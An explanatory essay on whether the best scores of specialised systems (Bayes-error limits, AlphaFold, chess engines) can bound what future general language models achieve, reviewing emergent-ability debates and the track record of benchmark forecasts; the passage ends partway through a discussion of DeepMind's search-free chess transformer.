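# Using specialised AI systems to set upper bounds on future language models

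## The argument from specialised systems and what it assumes

A general language model is a program trained on a broad mass of text, often along with images and other data, and used for many different tasks. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models are examples. A specialised system is designed, trained or tuned for a single task or field, such as playing chess or predicting the shapes of proteins. Researchers compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers, for instance by the percentage that are correct.

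Forecasts of what general models will be able to do usually extend a trend in past scores, but they can also start from the best specialised system for a task. Suppose a team has worked for years on one problem, collected data for it, and built a system that answers 70% of the questions correctly. For a general model, the same problem is one among thousands. It seems reasonable to expect that general models will not do much better than 70%, and so to treat the specialised score as an upper bound, a score that future models will not exceed.

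This argument has no standard name or canonical statement. Writers on the future of AI use or attack parts of it in passing. It needs an extra premise that people rarely spell out, though it sounds like common sense when put loosely. How far one should trust the forecast depends on which premise that is.

### What a specialised score shows on its own

Three quantities are enough to state the argument. S is the best score any specialised system has reached so far on some task. G is the best score any general language model will have reached on that task by a chosen future date. M is the highest score that a system of any kind could reach from the given inputs.

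By definition, neither S nor G can exceed M, but the definitions do not imply that G is below S. On its own, a specialised system gives only a lower bound on M, because it shows that a score of S is possible but not how much higher a score could be.

M is often less than 100%, because the inputs may not fully determine the answer. In classification, where a system sorts each input into one of a few classes, statisticians call the unavoidable share of mistakes the Bayes error, and M is 100% minus that share. Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee*, describe the Bayes error as a property of a fixed probability distribution, so changing the mix of cases changes the limit. For a yes-or-no question, let p be the probability that the answer is yes, given everything in the input. The best policy is to answer yes when p is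 above one half and no when it is below. This policy fails with probability min(p, 1 − p), the smaller of the two numbers, and the Bayes error is the average of that probability over all inputs.

The definition of M covers every possible function from inputs to answers, however much computing it would take, so M can be 100% on a task that nobody will ever master. For example, a message encrypted with a good modern cipher can fully determine the original text, even though no feasible computer could recover it. A wide gap between S and M therefore means that improvement is possible in principle, but it may never be achieved. M also depends on which inputs are given, so a model that calls other software to look up further facts is doing a different task with a different M.

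Machine-learning researchers already use S in this one-sided way. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses the error rate of the best existing model as an upper bound on the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve. Its example is the Vision Transformer, an image-recognition network, which had an error rate of 0.05% on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The lowest possible error rate is therefore at most 0.05%, and M is at least 99.95%. This bound does not show how much of the remaining error a better system could remove.

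### An invented example

Suppose that systems in a benchmark have to predict from a customer's letter of complaint whether the customer later cancelled the contract. (The example and its numbers are invented.) For every letter, the more likely outcome happens 90% of the time. Then min(p, 1 − p) is always 0.1, and M is 90%.

No general model will ever average more than 90% on this task, whatever its size or training. If the best specialised system scores 88%, a forecast that general models will not beat it can be wrong by at most 2 points. If the best specialised system scores 60%, the same forecast can be wrong by as much as 30 points, because a future general model could beat the specialised system by that much or not at all.

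The 90% ceiling applies to the long-run average, so a single test score can exceed it by luck. On a test of 1,000 letters, a system that always gave the best possible answer would score above 91% about one time in seven. A score far above the ceiling needs another explanation. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, suggest test-set overfitting, meaning the model has in some way adapted to the particular test questions.

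### Two premises that turn the score into an upper bound

One way to get from S to a limit on G is to show, from facts about the task, that S is within some small amount e of M. Then M is at most S + e, and since G can never exceed M, G is also at most S + e. This is a true upper bound for every possible system, including language models, so it holds for any architecture, budget or date.

The hard part is establishing that S is close to M. The score alone is not evidence of that. A score that has not improved for years isn't really evidence either, since the people working on the task may have run out of ideas, data or money. The forecaster needs separate evidence about how far the inputs determine the answer. For example, Ishida and colleagues say that medical images tend to have a higher Bayes error than ordinary photographs, since even trained technologists can disagree about the correct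 label. Where the answer follows entirely from the question, as in a well-posed mathematics problem, M is 100%, so this argument gives a useful bound only when the specialised system is already nearly perfect.

The other way is to assume that a general model cannot beat a system built for the task with the same data, compute and base model (the existing model from which the developers start). Anyone who accepts this equal-resources premise can skip the question of M and forecast that G will stay at or below S. The reasoning is that a system with one job can use all its capacity for that job. *Task-Adaptive Pretrained Language Models via Clustered-Importance Sampling* (2024), a paper on choosing training data for narrow purposes, gives this some support by reporting that a generalist has to be much larger than a specialist to reach the same accuracy.

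The same finding shows how the premise can fail as a forecast, because developers do make general models much larger. The premise compares two systems with equal resources, while the forecast compares today's specialised system with a later general model that may have been trained with far more data and compute. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) contains a theorem about the extreme case. It uses excess loss, the part of a model's prediction error that goes beyond the uncertainty in the data. If a generalist has zero excess loss on an even mixture of tasks, it has zero excess loss on each task, and so it matches every specialist at the specialist's own task. No real model is that good, but the theorem shows that the specialist's advantage comes from limits on capacity, data or training, which developers can relax.

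Even at equal resources the premise is doubtful, because narrow training is sometimes a poor use of them. *Specialist or Generalist?* (2023) reports experiments in which researchers fine-tuned (further trained) two sizes of LLaMA, a language model from Meta, on between 2,000 and 10,000 examples of particular tasks. Judging the sentiment of a text is a very narrow task, but it still took at least 10,000 examples to bring out what the model could do. Adding general instruction data improved the specialists on two broad groups of tasks, most of all when task-specific examples were scarce, but made almost no difference on one narrow task built from Yelp data. So a specialised system trained only on its own task may perform worse than one the same data and compute could have produced.

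*On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (Nolfi, 2023) describes an experiment in which Lee and colleagues trained a single network to play many Atari games by imitating players that had each learned one game. The combined network outperformed some of its teachers at their own games, which Nolfi attributes to practice on one game carrying over to others. Because it outperformed only some of them, the result is consistent with specialised systems usually doing better than general ones, but it shows that they don't always.

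The argument has two further gaps when the forecast runs years ahead. First, developers can put task-specific effort into general models. *Large language models are general but not that general*, a letter on DeepLearning.AI's site, describes progress at the frontier as piecemeal, with many manual decisions about which data to train on. If a developer buys or makes data for a task, the specialised system's main advantage shrinks or disappears, and the developer's model still counts as general. Second, specialised systems keep improving. *AI 2030*, a study by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, forecasts that tools for particular scientific domains will keep getting better alongside general ones. Strictly, the equal-resources premise limits G by the best specialised system that someone could build at the future date, which is higher than today's S by an unknown amount. To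 use today's figure, a forecaster has to assume that the specialised field has stalled or leave a margin for its growth.

### Why one system supports opposite forecasts

People also use specialised systems to argue that general models will become very capable. In *What will GPT 2030 look like*, Steinhardt (2023) cites the superhuman abilities of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. He infers that a general model of 2030 could have these abilities too, for instance if its developers trained it on similar data. His argument treats each specialised system as an existence proof, a working demonstration that a level of performance is possible.

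So two observers can agree about AlphaFold's performance, yet one concludes that general models will do no better and the other that at least this level is possible. The first conclusion assumes either that AlphaFold is already near the limit of what its inputs allow, or that a model that does many tasks cannot match a system built for one. Steinhardt draws the second conclusion, which needs neither assumption because it is a claim about M, and S is a lower bound on M. To forecast that general models will in fact reach S, he would also have to assume that someone will supply the data and compute, and his wording is conditional on that.

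The two conclusions are also compatible. If S is very close to M, a forecaster can believe both that general models may well catch up with the specialised system and that they will gain almost nothing beyond it.

A human expert's score, like a specialised system's, proves that a task can be done that well, but it is not necessarily the limit for language models. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) gives two reasons why models might exceed it: they train on far more text than any person reads, and developers add reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers without needing a human to demonstrate them.

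### How firm a bound can be

"General models will not exceed 90%" can be a theorem, an estimate or a hunch, and the wording does not reveal which.

Proving a limit requires knowing how the labels were produced, so proof is rarely possible outside constructed cases. Ushio and colleagues give a textbook construction that takes two classes that do not overlap and flips each label with a fixed probability. If that probability is 10%, M is exactly 90%, as in the letters of complaint. Renggli and colleagues similarly add known amounts of label noise to real datasets to test whether methods for estimating the Bayes error track the change.

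A probabilistic bound replaces knowledge of M with an estimate and a stated chance of error. Ishida and colleagues estimate the Bayes error by obtaining p for each of n inputs and averaging the smaller of p and 1 − p. If the values of p are correct, the estimate lies within √(ln(2/δ) / (8n)) of the true Bayes error with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 inputs and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), this margin is about 0.7 percentage points.

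The difficulty is the condition that p is correct. In practice, researchers estimate p by asking many people to label each input and taking the share who say yes. Ishida and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 test photographs with around 50 human labels each, and concluded that the Vision Transformer had reached the limit or was about to. Ushio and colleagues point out that the estimated Bayes error was larger than the error the Vision Transformer had already achieved. Since S cannot exceed M, the estimate had to be wrong. They explain that the original dataset's labels effectively reflect the images before they were shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, whereas the CIFAR-10H labellers saw the shrunken versions and were less sure, so the estimate was for a harder task than the one on the benchmark.

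Another flaw is less serious. Ushio and colleagues prove that when each image has only a limited number of labels, the estimated Bayes error is biased downward, never upward. The resulting ceiling is slightly too high, so the upper bound is looser but still holds. For the CIFAR-10H figures, they put this bias at under 0.3 percentage points, whereas the earlier analysis showed only that it was below 56.

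The method can also fail when the stated probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the cases given a probability of 70% turn out to be yes. If a dataset has equal numbers of yes and no answers, a labeller who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, but the method returns a Bayes error of 50% even if the inputs determine every answer. *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML* (2020) describes estimating the Bayes error from a finite dataset as inherently difficult, and traces work on it back to 1975. All these methods are for classification, so a forecaster has to argue about M in some other way when the measure is a rating in a game or the quality of a long program.

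The equal-resources premise yields a rule of thumb, which may be a good one. A forecaster can attach a probability to it, such as 80% that no general model will pass S within three years. The forecaster arrives at that number by judging research budgets, data and past cases, not by applying a formula, so its reliability has to be checked against how often such forecasts came true.

### Why want such a bound, and Carlini's objection

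Despite these weaknesses, a bound from a specialised system has advantages over a trend forecast. Bowman explains that scaling laws, which relate a model's size, data and compute to its performance, predict how well the model will guess the next piece of text, but mostly not when it will acquire a specific skill. Some abilities seem to appear abruptly as models grow. A bound from a specialised system does not rely on scaling laws, and it concerns a single task, which is usually what decision-makers care about. It is also a number, so anyone can check whether later models exceed it.

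*My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025) raises the most direct objection to any attempt to set such bounds. Sceptics often compare language models to towers or hot-air balloons, which can be made to go higher but will never reach the moon. Nicholas Carlini, who studies the security of language models, replies that physical laws explain why towers and balloons fall short, and that no such law exists for language models. He argues that the limits people believe in are assumptions, and says he made one himself. Around 2021, he thought it obvious that training a model to predict the next word could not produce coherent text beyond a few paragraphs.

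This objection weakens the equal-resources premise but not the bound S + e. When the inputs determine the answer only 90% of the time, the task itself limits every system, as gravity limits the balloon. The equal-resources premise is the sort of line that Carlini distrusts, because it is a plausible assumption about what one approach can do compared with another, and no law supports it.

Carlini's example of the vacuum tube shows how such an assumption can fail. Physics ruled out a computer with a million vacuum tubes per square inch, and that limit was real, but it stopped mattering for building computers once engineers invented the transistor. The same argument can be applied to a bound that Nolfi proposed for language models. He suggested that they can acquire only the kinds of ability that the people who wrote their training text had, though they might exercise these abilities better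 than any single person. His reason was that the models learn passively from text, unlike AlphaZero, which learns by trial and error and found strategies new to human players. By the time Carlini wrote, developers had added trial and error. He describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made its r1 model by giving an earlier model hard problems and training it towards whatever had produced correct answers. Nolfi's reasoning may still hold for models that only imitate text, but developers had moved on to models that also learn by trial and error.

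Carlini expects something fundamental to get in the way of exponential growth, but he admits that he has no idea what it will be. He is also unsure whether the burden of proof falls on those who extend the trend or on those who expect it to break. He advises anyone who believes in a limit to commit in advance to a specific line and agree to change their mind if a model crosses it. A specialised system's score makes such a line easy to draw. Whoever draws it should also write down which premise it rests on, because a model beating a bound of S + e reveals a mistake about the task, its inputs or the test, while a model that beats a bound that assumes equal resources may simply have had more resources.

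## Forecasts from trends and emergent abilities, and how they fared

The usual way to forecast language models' performance is to extrapolate past scores against time, computing power or some other measure. A bound taken from a specialised system is useful only if it improves on these trend forecasts for at least some tasks. The best-known weakness of trend forecasts, which Bowman raised, is that they can miss abilities that appear abruptly.

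### Emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph of performance against scale, the score stays close to random guessing up to some scale and then climbs well above it. They measure scale by parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) or by training compute (the total arithmetic operations in training, counted in FLOPs). Many of their examples use few-shot prompting, in which the user puts a few solved problems in the model's input instead of training it further.

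*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), cites models with 6 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters that got 1%, 8% and 80% of three-digit additions right, respectively. The scores of the two smaller models would have given little reason to expect 80% from the largest.

A benchmark score that stays flat as models grow is easily mistaken for a limit of the approach. GPT-3, even at 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance when given one solved example on Word in Context, a benchmark that asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, by scaling to 540 billion parameters.

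Factors other than scale also matter. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, a version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while two models more than twice its size did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in design may explain this. They also warn that some abilities may never appear and that others may appear and then level off.

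A figure by Wei and colleagues shows general models passing records held by systems fine-tuned for the task. With few-shot prompting, GPT-3 set new records on two question-answering benchmarks, PaLM on three arithmetic benchmarks, and Flamingo, a model that handles images and text, on six benchmarks of questions about images. Wei and colleagues picked these eleven cases to illustrate a change in the field, so the cases do not show how often specialised records fall. But they show that by 2022 the best specialised score was not a safe upper bound, and that a general model could make up for its lack of fine-tuning by being much larger.

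Wei and colleagues add that these results are not necessarily emergent, because the scores rose smoothly with scale. On these eleven benchmarks, forecasters could have extended the curve to predict that general models would take the record, but they would have been wrong to treat the record as an upper limit.

### How much of the jump comes from the metric

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many apparent jumps in ability come from how researchers score the answers. If a model gets each token (a word or piece of a word) right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, then a five-token answer is fully correct with probability p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 33% to 77%, while the average number of wrong tokens, 5(1 − p), falls from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25.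 Counting only fully correct answers can therefore make steady improvement look sudden.

Their general version assumes that a model's prediction error per token falls as a power of its size. A model with N parameters predicts each token correctly with probability p = exp(−(N/c)^α), with c positive and α negative, so p rises smoothly towards 1 as N grows. Accuracy on an answer of L tokens is roughly p^L, which stays near zero up to larger model sizes when L is large. Small tests exaggerate the effect. If p is 0.3, a five-token answer is right about 0.24% of the time, so a model will usually score exactly zero on a 100-question test.

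Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens would have to change to correct each one, the sharp jumps became gradual improvement. When they generated more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities other researchers had claimed on BIG-Bench appeared under two metrics. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only when the model rates the correct option as the most likely.

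Wei and colleagues had already noticed that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the probability models gave to the right answers improved with scale even while their accuracy stayed near chance. But they could not use this to predict the size at which accuracy would start to rise. That is a problem for forecasters whichever side is right about emergence, because people usually want to know whether a model will get the answer right, and a partly right answer is often useless to them.

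Berti and colleagues doubt that counting wrong tokens is a good measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 gets one token wrong but is off by 7,000. They also point to sudden improvements that appear even with smoother metrics. Du and colleagues, for example, trained models of three sizes and still found abrupt improvement on two exam-style benchmarks when they scored the probabilities the models gave to the options. Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into web text and found that models abruptly began to learn the facts above a certain size, even when they measured learning by prediction error.

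More recent work suggests that chance in training explains some of the disagreement. The random seed is a number that sets a network's starting values and the order of its training data. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that runs with different seeds can fall into two clusters, one that does well at the task and one that does poorly. A graph with one run per size looks smooth if the runs come from the same cluster, and jumps when they switch from the low cluster to the high one. Berti and colleagues describe similar experiments with 200 to 250 small networks at each size, where the probability of a successful run rose smoothly with scale. So a forecaster could perhaps predict the odds of success, but not whether a particular expensive training run would succeed.

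Across large numbers of models, progress looks gradual. Sun and Wang, whose work Berti and colleagues summarise, examined 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. However, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, which the choice of a pass-or-fail metric cannot explain. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) also mentions the possibility that larger models simply get predictably better at using the examples in a prompt.

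*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested. The evidence supports the view that the way tasks are scored produces many of the published jumps, but not all. Neither side offers a general way to predict when a score near zero will rise, though researchers have since tried to get early warning by fine-tuning smaller models.

### The record on benchmarks

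Trend forecasts are more accurate when they average over many tasks. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) tested this with 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, spanning a 100,000-fold range of compute. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the smaller models' scores and used it to predict the larger models' scores. For whole benchmarks, predictions across a tenfold increase in compute were off by an average of 6 percentage points.

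Individual tasks were harder to predict. More than half had errors under 10%, but some had far larger ones, particularly among multiple-choice tasks. Epoch AI also found that forecasts are only possible once models have made some progress on a task, because forecasters can't tell from the scores of poorly performing models how steep the later rise will be. Other methods may therefore be useful, since people who ask about a dangerous or valuable ability usually want to know about one task, and may ask before models can do it at all.

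People who made forecasts by judgement did worse. In mid-2021 Steinhardt ran a contest in which superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, predicted scores on two benchmarks for June 2022. In 2023 the newsletter Planned Obsolescence compared their forecasts with the results. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic and professional subjects, the best score was then 44%. The superforecasters expected 57%, and the result was 68%. On MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, the best score had been about 7% when the benchmark came out. The superforecasters expected about 13% and thought anything over 20% extremely unlikely, but the result was 50%.

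The forecast error was larger on MATH, where models had started near zero. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on it than the superforecasters did. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset", which introduced the benchmark in 2021, had made a similar mistake. It reported that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and said that substantial progress would need better algorithms if the trend continued.

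Some forecasters then improved. In mid-2022 Steinhardt gave probability distributions for benchmark scores in July 2023, and the results fell at his 41st percentile for MATH and his 66th for MMLU, both close to the middle. But two results are not much evidence of skill. In a larger forecasting tournament in late 2022, superforecasters still underestimated progress on benchmarks, while machine-learning researchers did reasonably well, according to Steinhardt.

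Expert forecasts have erred in both directions. Planned Obsolescence describes two surveys by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Experts surveyed in 2016 overestimated progress in games and robotics and underestimated it in language and programming. Those surveyed in mid-2022 expected it to be years before an AI could write an essay for a high-school history class, but ChatGPT could do it within months. The main risk in setting an upper bound on language models by intuition is therefore setting it too low.

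### From release date to benchmark score

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, several of them at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, published a forecast of how well language-model agents would perform. Agents are models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. One of the benchmarks in the forecast was SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of real software problems that a model has to fix.

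Pimpale and colleagues made the forecast in two steps. They first took ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models and pick the better one. The site turns these choices into Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a model gains points by beating others. Using only models that were the best yet when released, they fitted a straight line from release date to Elo. This line gives an expected rating for the best model at any later date.

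The second step converts that Elo rating into a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve, score = σ(e·Elo + f), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) and forecasters choose the constants e and f to fit existing models. The curve flattens as it approaches 100% and never passes it. Using Elo lets forecasters draw on general ability data from many models, even when few of them have been tested on the particular benchmark.

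Pimpale and colleagues tested six forecasting methods by fitting them to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones, using 38 models and six benchmarks. Predicting Elo from release date, then benchmark scores from Elo, had a typical error of about 9.5 percentage points. The error was 12.5 points when they predicted scores directly from release date, and nearly 20 when they predicted Elo from compute instead. The most accurate method, with an error of 8.2 points, replaced Elo with a summary of each model's scores on other benchmarks. They chose Elo anyway because nearly every leading model had a rating. The tests included only a few models that were the best yet when released, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

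The forecast also depends on elicitation, the effort put into getting a model's best performance. With a simple set of tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified. The best public system known to use the same model solved 62.2%, with more computing per problem and prompts written for the benchmark. The 29-point gap is about three times the method's typical error, so Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for January 2026, of 54% with low elicitation and 87% with the best available. For Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, the two forecasts were 55% and 66%. They thought all four forecasts might be too low because the method did not account for models that spend much more computing on each answer.

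SWE-bench Verified turned out to be a poor test of the higher forecast. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark, which The Decoder covered in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% of these 138 had tests that reject correct solutions.

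Problems with faulty tests make up about 16% of the benchmark. If those tests rejected every correct solution except the expected one, a model that had never seen the problems could score only about 84%. The best achievable score is probably higher, since a faulty test can still accept some correct answers. But the forecast of 87% came from a curve that assumed a model could reach 100%, and a model could reach 87% partly by remembering solutions. A trend forecast therefore needs an estimate of the best achievable score, just as a bound from a specialised system does.

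### Steinhardt's forecast for 2030

In his post on "GPT2030", his name for a typical large model of 2030, Steinhardt extrapolates trends in many abilities at once. He argues that people tend to take the current state of the art and add whatever improvement feels reasonable, which makes them underestimate progress in a fast-moving field. He prefers to measure the past rate of progress, extend it, and then look for reasons it might slow down or speed up.

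He expects models to process words at five times human speed, with a range from half to twenty times. He also estimates that the computing power used to train such a model could run enough copies to do 1.8 million years of human work, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million. Based on recent benchmark gains and forecasts from Metaculus, a website that collects predictions, he expects superhuman coding, hacking and mathematics.

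The mathematical forecasts that Steinhardt cites have proved too cautious, if anything. Metaculus's median forecast for an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2028, but general models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Metaculus also predicted a score of 92% on the MATH benchmark by 2025. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even models with 13 billion parameters can now reach about 94% on the benchmark's hardest level. Steinhardt's own prediction, that GPT2030 will be better than most professional mathematicians at proving well-posed theorems, still has several years to come true.

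His argument from AlphaFold and AlphaZero has no trend in language models' scores to extend, so it depends on developers training a general model on similar data. He argues that they will, because ordinary text is running short and companies would gain from models that can both discuss proteins and edit them. The olympiad forecast was based on progress in general models, so its success does not support this argument.

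### Drawing an upper boundary from observed scores

Zhang and colleagues come closest to forecasting an upper bound from trends. They ask what score developers can expect to reach with a given amount of training compute after applying the best current methods of further training. They gathered results for about 5,000 existing models and tested more than 2,000 others on six benchmarks.

At each level of compute, they estimate the 98th percentile of scores rather than the highest score, which a few unusual models would distort. The boundary is an S-shaped curve, q(z) = y₀ + L·σ(a + βz), where z is the logarithm of the compute used to train the underlying model, y₀ is the floor, L is the height of the rise, and a and β set its position and steepness. At 10²⁴ FLOPs, the boundary is 54% on the hardest level of MATH and 56% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

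This is an upper bound with a stated probability, and it can be tested on later models. Zhang and colleagues divided models released up to March 2025 into four periods, fitted the boundary to one period, and checked it against the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. They then tested about 2,400 models released between April 2024 and March 2026 that were not on the original leaderboard. The old boundary held for most tasks, and the main exceptions were in mathematics.

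For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated performance limit on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. The models had not become larger, so better training must account for the change. The limit therefore describes what current methods can do with a given budget, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a new method could raise it.

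The bound applies at a fixed level of compute, so developers who double their budgets move along the curve to a higher score without breaking the bound. Predicting the score of the best model of 2028 would also require forecasting spending, which forecasters have found difficult. In the 2022 tournament, both experts and superforecasters expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost between $100 million and $180 million, whereas Planned Obsolescence predicted that a run would pass $1 billion by 2025.

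### Reasoning from the difficulty of the task

These methods have little data to use when current systems score near zero. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that forecasters should then ask how hard the task is and what resources it requires. He accepts that extrapolation is often better for tasks that models can already do to some degree, but thinks it makes people imagine future AI as just a better version of today's. He cites AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do, which left out question answering, programming and mathematics.

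Erdil uses the human brain as an existence proof. For any mental task that people can do, he lists resources that should be enough to build a network that does it too:

- about 10¹⁵ operations per second to run the network;
- about 10²⁴ operations to train it, roughly what a brain performs by the age of 30;
- as much training data as a person encounters in a lifetime;
- a learning algorithm smaller than 100 megabytes, which is a limit set by the size of the genome, and which a search costing less than 10⁴⁵ operations could find.

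Erdil thinks that for most tasks, developers already have everything on this list except the algorithm. He guesses that they have used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations searching for it so far, and that the total will grow a thousandfold by 2030. He assumes the algorithm is equally likely to be found within each factor of ten between today's total and 10⁴⁵. A thousandfold increase covers 3 of the remaining 15 to 19 factors of ten, which gives a chance of 16% to 20%. Erdil puts it at about 20%, then halves that to 10% to allow for the model being wrong. He believes the true chance of human-level AI by 2030 is higher, since developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

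The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that each factor of ten is equally likely, for which he has no direct evidence. Nobody can check the estimate until 2030, and even then a single outcome would be weak evidence about whether 10% was right.

His criticism of extrapolation is easier to test, and it holds up well. The superforecasters' worst miss was on MATH, where models had started at about 7%, and Epoch AI independently found that low scores make poor starting points for extrapolation. In 2022, Wei and colleagues also listed BIG-Bench tasks on which no model beat chance. One was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains the puzzles, reported in *Claude Opus 5* that this model had scored 97.5% on the first version, so a score near zero in 2022 was not evidence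 of a lasting limit.

There is less evidence that reasoning from difficulty gives better forecasts. Erdil expects AI to reach human level first on tasks where it has plenty of data and where evolution has not given people especially efficient algorithms. This would put scientific reasoning ahead of perception and movement. The errors in the 2016 survey's forecasts fit that order, since language and programming advanced faster than experts expected and robotics more slowly. But Erdil wrote in 2025, when those results were already known, so the fit does not count as a successful prediction.

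The brain is also an imprecise guide to any one task, since a machine may go well beyond human performance. For a task such as chess, a specialised system is a second existence proof, and its measured score can be far above the human level. Forecasters can use this score even when general models are still too weak to show a trend.

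## Chess: a specialised system far ahead of general models

Chess programs have been stronger than any person for decades, and no general language model playing without such a program has come near the best of them. The strongest program's rating has therefore been a correct upper bound on general models so far, but a very loose one. A forecaster can get a closer reference point by asking whether the model chooses its moves in a single step, after reasoning in writing, or by searching through future positions.

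### The Elo scale

Chess players measure strength in Elo points, the scale that Chatbot Arena borrowed. It turns the difference between two ratings into an expected score, where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. In the form that Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, use, a player rated R who meets an opponent rated Rₒ has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rₒ − R)/400)).

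Suppose a player rated 2300 meets one rated 2000. The exponent is −300/400, or −0.75, and 10^−0.75 is about 0.178, so E is 1/1.178, or 0.85. Over 100 games the stronger player should score about 85 points. A rating gap of 400 gives an expected score of 91%, and a gap of 800 gives 99%.

The rating formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings, so the zero point is arbitrary. The same rating can therefore represent different levels of skill in two groups of players who never meet, and 1800 on one website may correspond to 1600 on another.

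Ratings from a few games are also imprecise. Kolasani and colleagues estimate the standard error as 1/√I, where I is the sum of E(1 − E)(ln 10/400)² over all games and E is the expected score in each game. For 32 games against evenly matched opponents, E is 0.5 and the standard error is about 61 points, so the 95% interval extends about 120 points on either side of the rating. The interval is wider when opponents are much stronger or weaker, because a game with a nearly certain result adds little information.

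### Why engines are strong

A chess engine is a program that chooses moves. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes the open-source engine Stockfish as the strongest at the time. Stockfish's strength comes from combining evaluation with search.

Evaluation scores a position to estimate which side stands better. Stockfish now does this partly with a small neural network built to run fast. In search, the engine looks ahead by trying a move, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those replies and so on, and evaluates the positions at the end. It assumes that each side will pick what is best for itself, so it scores a move by the position after the opponent's best reply.

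A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so two moves by each side give about 810,000 possible sequences. Stockfish skips most of them with a method called alpha-beta pruning. Once it has found a move that keeps the game level, it can reject another move if it finds one reply that wins its queen, without checking the remaining replies.

Leela Chess Zero, another leading engine, learned from games against itself, as AlphaZero did, and its search concentrates on continuations that look promising. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, ran a tournament that shows how much search adds. Leela was rated 2418 using only its network's evaluations and 2858 with 400 rounds of search per move. By the Elo formula, that 440-point difference means the version with search would score 93% against the version without it. Search added 478 points to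 AlphaZero's rating.

Chess engines are still improving. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that a new network design made Leela over 100 Elo points stronger, whereas 14 months of development had added about 46 points to Stockfish. Leela then beat Stockfish in the final of a computer chess cup. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, from a list that ranks engines against one another.

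Nobody knows what rating perfect play would earn, so using Stockfish's rating as an upper bound on general models relies on the equal-resources premise. The bound also needs some margin for further progress in chess engines.

### Chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how well a network could play chess if it never searched, in a paper first released as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. They used a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, but trained it only on chess.

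The training data came from 10 million games on Lichess, a free chess website, which yielded about 530 million positions. The chess engine Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position, estimating the chance of winning. This produced 15.3 billion labelled examples and would have taken a single processor about 8,864 days.

The largest network has 270 million parameters. It takes a position and one candidate move as input, and outputs probabilities for 128 ranges of winning chance between 0% and 100%. To choose a move, the program runs each legal move through the network's layers once and takes the one with the highest expected chance of winning, without examining the opponent's replies.

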